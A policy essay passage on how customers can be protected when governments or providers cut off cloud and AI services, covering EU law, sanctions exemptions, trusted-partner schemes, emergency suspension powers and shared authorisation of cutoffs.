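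Microsoft's second safeguard is a store of backup code in Switzerland. If a court required the company to suspend services, European partners would have the legal right to use the code to keep them running. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company would put these arrangements in place "if we ever find ourselves losing", according to Fortune. That could be too late, since a partner needs months to learn to run a large cloud. The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* points out that Smith didn't specify which code he meant.

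To run a service from the stored source code, a partner also needs data centres, trained staff, the customers' data and a way to fix new security flaws without Microsoft's engineers. A convincing test would be for a partner to rebuild one service from the code and run it for a month without Microsoft's help. Microsoft didn't mention such a test in its announcement.

### Clouds run by local companies

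A customer gets more protection if a company other than the provider already runs the machines. In France, the consultancy Capgemini and the telecoms company Orange set up a joint venture called Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud and office software under French control. In Germany, an SAP subsidiary called Delos Cloud is building a similar service for public bodies, with German staff in German data centres.

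With this arrangement, Microsoft can't close a ministry's account by itself, and a US order to Microsoft doesn't directly bind the French operator. But the software still comes from Microsoft. If Washington stopped the updates, the operator could keep running the last version, but its known security flaws would accumulate. Washington could also threaten the operator. Capgemini and SAP do a lot of business in the United States, so they have reason to fear its sanctions. The Dutch provider ProcoliX dropped the ICC before any sanctions covered the court itself.

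An article in Lawfare calls the "sovereign" clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google "disingenuous", and warns that these companies' influence over internet rules could do harm in developing countries. The first charge is fair when an American company still operates the service and has only moved the data to Europe. It is less fair to Bleu and Delos, which have local operators. But a local government can also order a local operator to cut off service. A French ministry has little to fear from that, but a newspaper that investigates the French government might prefer a foreign provider.

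### Switching under the EU's Data Act

The EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, covers cloud providers that serve customers in the EU, wherever the provider has its headquarters. Since September 2025 it has given customers a right to move to another provider or to their own machines. As adopted in 2023, its main rules are:

- A provider can't demand more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave.
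- It then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. It has to keep the service running in the meantime.
- The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.
- From 12 January 2027 the provider can't charge for the switch.

A customer can use these rights to leave a provider it no longer trusts, but they don't guarantee the customer as much time when the provider ends the contract. Another part of the act presumes that a term is unfair if it lets one business end the contract at unreasonably short notice. But this part applies only to terms about data that one business imposes on another, and it makes an exception for serious grounds, which would probably include a legal ban.

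The act also helps less with AI models than with storage. It is debatable whether a hosted model counts as a service the act covers. Even if it does, customers can take their instructions, test cases and records elsewhere, but not the model.

Amsterdam Trade Bank, Nayara and Khan all lost their services before the switching rules applied, so their cases don't show how well the rules work. Even under those rules, Amsterdam Trade Bank would have been short of time. If it had given notice on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a two-month notice period would still have been running when the United States sanctioned it 41 days later.

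### Sovereignty levels for public buyers

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Fable 5, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission wants to reduce the EU's shortage of data centres and its dependence on a few foreign cloud companies, according to *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech. EU-based providers had about 29 per cent of the European cloud market in 2017, and their share has fallen since.

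The proposal sorts cloud services into four levels. This summary draws on Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* and Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*:

| Level | What the provider has to show |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has an establishment in the EU, keeps customer data there and meets basic security and transparency rules |
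| 2 | It is independent of countries outside the EU |
| 3 | It meets EU criteria on ownership, control and staff |
| 4 | It has full control and transparency over its supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU |

A provider can operate in the EU without any of these levels. Public bodies would assess their own risks and could then require a certain level when they buy, with defence in the most critical tier. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) adds that public buyers would have to put open-source software first, and that the Commission could extend the risk-assessment duty later without a new law.

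Foreign providers could still reach level 3 if the Commission approved their home country. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, that country's authorities must not be in a position to use the provider to "impose a service interruption", and the country must not prevent the provider from supplying cutting-edge technology. The June order seems to breach the second condition. The first is even harder for the United States to meet because it concerns what officials could do, so a promise of restraint wouldn't satisfy it. Congress would probably have to change the law.

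The act would steer public money towards providers that are harder to compel, but it would not stop any cutoff. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to it, and they may well weaken it. The Atlantic Council's *Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a debate between Europeans who want to break away from American companies and others, including most member governments, who point out the lack of local alternatives.

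### Washington's case against digital sovereignty

The US government opposes such laws. In February 2026 the State Department reportedly told its diplomats, in a cable signed by Marco Rubio, to fight other countries' data sovereignty rules (Görgen, 2026, *How Trump’s Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty*). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed the Pax Silica alliance, made the economic case in an essay, where he mainly criticized a UN vision in which every country would own a minimum of computers, data and models.

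Helberg, in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, calls that vision "backward and counterproductive". He argues that a country that copies existing technology enters a crowded market and earns almost nothing, and that the leaders have moved on by the time it finishes. He thinks countries should specialise and buy the rest from partners they trust. His example is the United States, which had no national maker of 5G network equipment, so it bought the equipment from allies and focused on the software that runs on top.

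The argument is strong against forty governments each building a frontier model, which would be out of date within a year. But Helberg doesn't discuss cutoffs, and an organisation preparing for one has a smaller aim than winning a market. A hospital that keeps a modest model on its own machines as a backup only needs it to sort referrals well enough for a few weeks.

The 5G example also weakens his argument. The United States was free to buy from Huawei, which was often cheaper, but shut the company out because it feared the Chinese government's influence over it. Europeans now have the same worry about American providers, though it is milder because the United States is their ally. Görgen's and Helberg's accounts suggest that Washington objects to the remedy without offering an alternative. Reiners thinks it could offer one without giving up much, by guaranteeing Europeans access to American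 technology.

### The blocking statute

The EU adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 to protect its companies from American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids EU companies, including subsidiaries that American companies have set up under the law of a member state, to obey the foreign laws listed in its annex. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply with one of these laws if refusing would seriously damage its interests.

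A German case has tested the statute on something very like a cloud cutoff. In November 2018, after Washington had put Bank Melli Iran back on its sanctions list, Telekom Deutschland gave notice to end the phone and internet contracts of the bank's Hamburg branch. Its parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The bank sued, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the statute's meaning in December 2021:

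1. A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons.
2. If the evidence suggests that it did so to comply with a named foreign law, it has to prove that it had another reason.
3. If it can't, a national court can cancel the termination, provided this doesn't do the company disproportionate harm.
4. In weighing that harm, the court should consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission.

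This gives a customer a remedy against over-compliance, because the provider has to explain its decision. The campaign group DAWN wants the statute to protect the ICC's suppliers and banks, but it does so only if the annex names the sanctions on the court. Even then, a company with a large American business could argue that serving the court would ruin it. The statute would be most useful to smaller European suppliers with no American business, which could cite it as a reason to keep serving the court.

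Microsoft would be in a worse position, because it serves Europe through companies with European headquarters. If the annex covered the ICC sanctions and OFAC withdrew its software licence, Microsoft's European subsidiary would break American law by serving the ICC and European law by stopping. A European court could fine the subsidiary, but it couldn't easily make engineers in the United States keep the software working.

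### Exceptions in sanctions law

In American sanctions law, the emergency powers act doesn't let the president block personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or publications and other information. These exceptions probably don't cover an office suite, because it is a paid service.

In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, and OFAC then issued general licences for aid organisations, food, medicine and medical devices. Some of these licences also cover software updates for medical devices, such as hospital scanners. It is unclear whether they cover a hosted model that sorts referrals, because the model isn't a device the hospital owns. A provider's lawyers may well decide that it isn't covered.

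OFAC can remove such doubts by naming cloud services. In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, it widened a general licence so that American companies could offer Iranians more communication tools, including the cloud services that support them. However, companies may still stay away. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service for storing and sharing code, restricted accounts in Iran in July 2019 and restored full service only in January 2021, after obtaining its own licence.

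Opponents of wider exemptions say that listed people will abuse them. A militia can set up a charity, and a sanctioned company can move its payments desk into an exempt clinic. This risk is easier to manage for hosted services than for goods. A provider can limit the exemption to named accounts, watch for unusual traffic and close an account that breaks the terms, whereas nobody can recall a shipment of medicine. The power to cut off access makes a generous exemption safer, as long as the provider uses that power only against abuse.

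Monitoring costs money, and a provider that makes a mistake may be fined. Governments could therefore promise not to penalise a provider that follows a licence in good faith and keeps records. They could also attach a minimum wind-down period to every listing, instead of deciding case by case whether a customer gets time to leave.

### Trusted partners

Three days after the June shutdown, country representatives at the G7 summit in France raised the idea of exempting allies. Diplomats told Reuters that the talks took place mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, around the opening dinner (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). One diplomat said the "trusted partners" could be countries or companies. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the leaders on the last day to discuss access, the first time AI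 chief executives had done so at a G7 summit (G7 Research Group).

The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that the G7 talks were exploratory and produced no agreement. Anthropic had been running a similar scheme, giving Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health bodies, until the June order interrupted that access. According to Anthropic, when Commerce let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, it at first approved only US organisations. Reiners notes that controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 talks.

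It matters a lot whether the partners are countries or companies. If France were a partner, the French government could vouch for a hospital in Lyon. If the hospital itself had to be a partner, American officials would decide about each foreign customer and could drop one without affecting the others. Washington could then target foreign customers more precisely than in June, when it could act against foreigners only by hurting American companies.

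Trusted-partner status would limit the power to cut off access only if the status were hard to revoke. An agreement could set public conditions for joining, require evidence and notice before removal, and keep existing services running during a dispute. Washington would object that a partner may leak the technology, and its suspicions about a South Korean telecoms company with Mythos access show that this concern is real. The case also shows that officials can deal with one organisation without cutting off its country.

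Allies would also need some way to hold Washington to the agreement. Europe has something to trade, because Washington wants its help with Chinese minerals and its controls on chipmaking machines. Reiners reports that the EU and Canada are already looking to work together to strengthen their bargaining power.

### Emergency powers that expire

Companies and researchers have also proposed rules for the government's own decisions. On the night of the June order, Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe AI, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order didn't meet that standard.

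Anthropic (2026) set out options in its *Advanced AI Framework*, also from June. The rules would cover developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required safety reports or the independent evaluation.
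2. The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on access to a model already in use. To restrain the agency, Anthropic suggests requiring it to sue for these measures. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could restrict a model before going to court, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

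These rules would probably have prevented the June order in the form it took. Amazon's report wasn't an independent evaluation, since Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, and it found behaviour that weaker models could reproduce. The equal-treatment rule would also have forced officials to explain why they acted against one company. Preventing the order would have been a good result if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but the same rules would slow the government down if an outsider found a serious flaw after release. An agency shouldn't have to wait for a formal evaluation when someone hands it working proof. Anthropic also stood to be regulated under the options it wrote. It lets governments choose among them, so a government could adopt the strong powers without the safeguards, or the safeguards without the powers.

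On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law for the leading AI companies, with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of AI progress. The government could block a model's release, and even a company's internal training or use of it. Amodei writes that such decisions would need "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). In the same essay he calls for blocking China's remote access to data centres, so he wants due process for American developers alongside firmer cutoffs of Chinese customers.

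Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposes a similar emergency power in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional vote to overrule him. These safeguards would apply whichever law the president used, and would also cover open-weight models. The think tank warns that without public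 rules, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

Bills in Congress have focused on inspection. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) complains that the June order offered "no due process for the affected company". He praises a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, for creating licensed auditors and a stronger federal testing agency, but finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. *The Frontier Act*, a later bill from Representative Trahan's office, also relies on licensed outside reviewers.

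Neither Anthropic nor the think tank says how many days an emergency suspension should last. One model is the temporary restraining order, which an American federal judge can issue in a civil case without hearing the other side. It expires after 14 days at most, unless the judge finds good cause to extend it for up to 14 more or the other side consents to an extension. If this rule had applied to the June order, Commerce would have had to defend the order in court by 26 June. Anthropic might have got Fable 5 back only a few days earlier, but a judge would have asked for the evidence that Lutnick never published. If the evidence was secret, a lawyer with security clearance could have challenged it on the company's behalf without revealing it, as British courts allow in some national security cases.

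An expiry date on a suspension has two weaknesses. Officials can renew the suspension repeatedly, so the law should require stronger evidence each time. They can also avoid the process by informally asking a company to cut off access, since an informal request doesn't expire. Congress could require companies to report such requests to the court that reviews the formal orders, which would create a record of the pressure but wouldn't end it.

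These proposals mostly leave out customers. Anthropic's proposal would give developers a fast route to court, but a hospital that lost access to the model would have to rely on the developer to sue. The reviewing judge could at least hear from customers and consider whether a narrower order would protect them.

### Who can press the switch

All these limits regulate the use of the power to cut off access. Another approach is to change who holds that power. A customer with its own copy of a model is safe from a remote cutoff, but the provider can't stop the customer, or a thief who breaks into the customer's systems, from misusing the model. Other designs fall between a hosted service and a customer-held copy.

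| Design | Who can stop misuse | Who can coerce the customer | How fast | Under a secret order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The provider | The provider and its government | Minutes | The provider obeys, and the customer finds out when the service stops |
| Local operator | The operator | The operator's government at once; the provider's by stopping updates | Minutes, or months through updates | The operator can keep running, but may not know why updates have stopped |
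| Code held by a third party | The provider, then whoever takes over the code | The provider's government, until the takeover works | Minutes to cut off, weeks or months to recover | The third party may not learn that it should release the code |
| Customer-held copy | Only the customer | The provider and its government, over new versions | Months | The copy keeps running |
| Shared authorisation | The provider and a reviewer together | Governments that control enough of the approvers | Hours or days | An approver abroad has to see the request before agreeing |

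Under shared authorisation, no single party can complete a cutoff. Suppose, hypothetically, that each approver, judging independently of the others, accepts 20 per cent of abusive cutoffs and rejects 10 per cent of justified ones.

| Rule | Abusive cutoffs that go ahead | Justified cutoffs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 20% | 10% |
| Two parties, both must agree | 4% | 19% |
| Three parties, any two must agree | 10.4% | 2.8% |
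| Three parties, all must agree | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three approvers reduces both wrongful cutoffs and missed misuse, whereas requiring all three protects customers but lets more misusers continue. If Washington can compel a provider that decides alone, every abusive order goes ahead. Under the two-of-three rule, if it can compel only one approver, it still needs one of the other two. If each has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. But if all three are American companies, Washington can compel them all, and the extra approvers give no protection against its orders.

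On a hosted service, shared authorisation is only a promise, because a provider that owns the machines can switch them off without the other approvers' consent. To make it a technical limit, a local operator would have to hold the machines, and the software would have to prevent a shutdown without enough approvals. Approval also takes time, and the hackers in the September 2025 espionage campaign worked at machine speed. The provider should therefore be able to block a single key for a day alone, and need a second approval only to keep it blocked or to close the whole account.

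Customer-held copies suit some customers better than others. Anthropic gave the US military Claude Gov on these terms, but it couldn't do the same for thousands of hospitals without raising the risk of theft. If each holder had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 18 per cent with 20 holders (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 63 per cent with 100.

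The theft of a model matters less once anyone can download an equally good one. Cutting off access then prevents little misuse, but the power to do so still gives the provider and its government leverage over customers such as hospitals. When open-weight models catch up with a provider's older models, the provider could therefore license copies of those to hospitals, courts and ministries, while keeping its newest models hosted. Few providers will want to, because a copy exposes trade secrets and gives customers less reason to keep paying. Public buyers could require such a license in their contracts and keep the older model as a fallback in case they lose access to the newer one.
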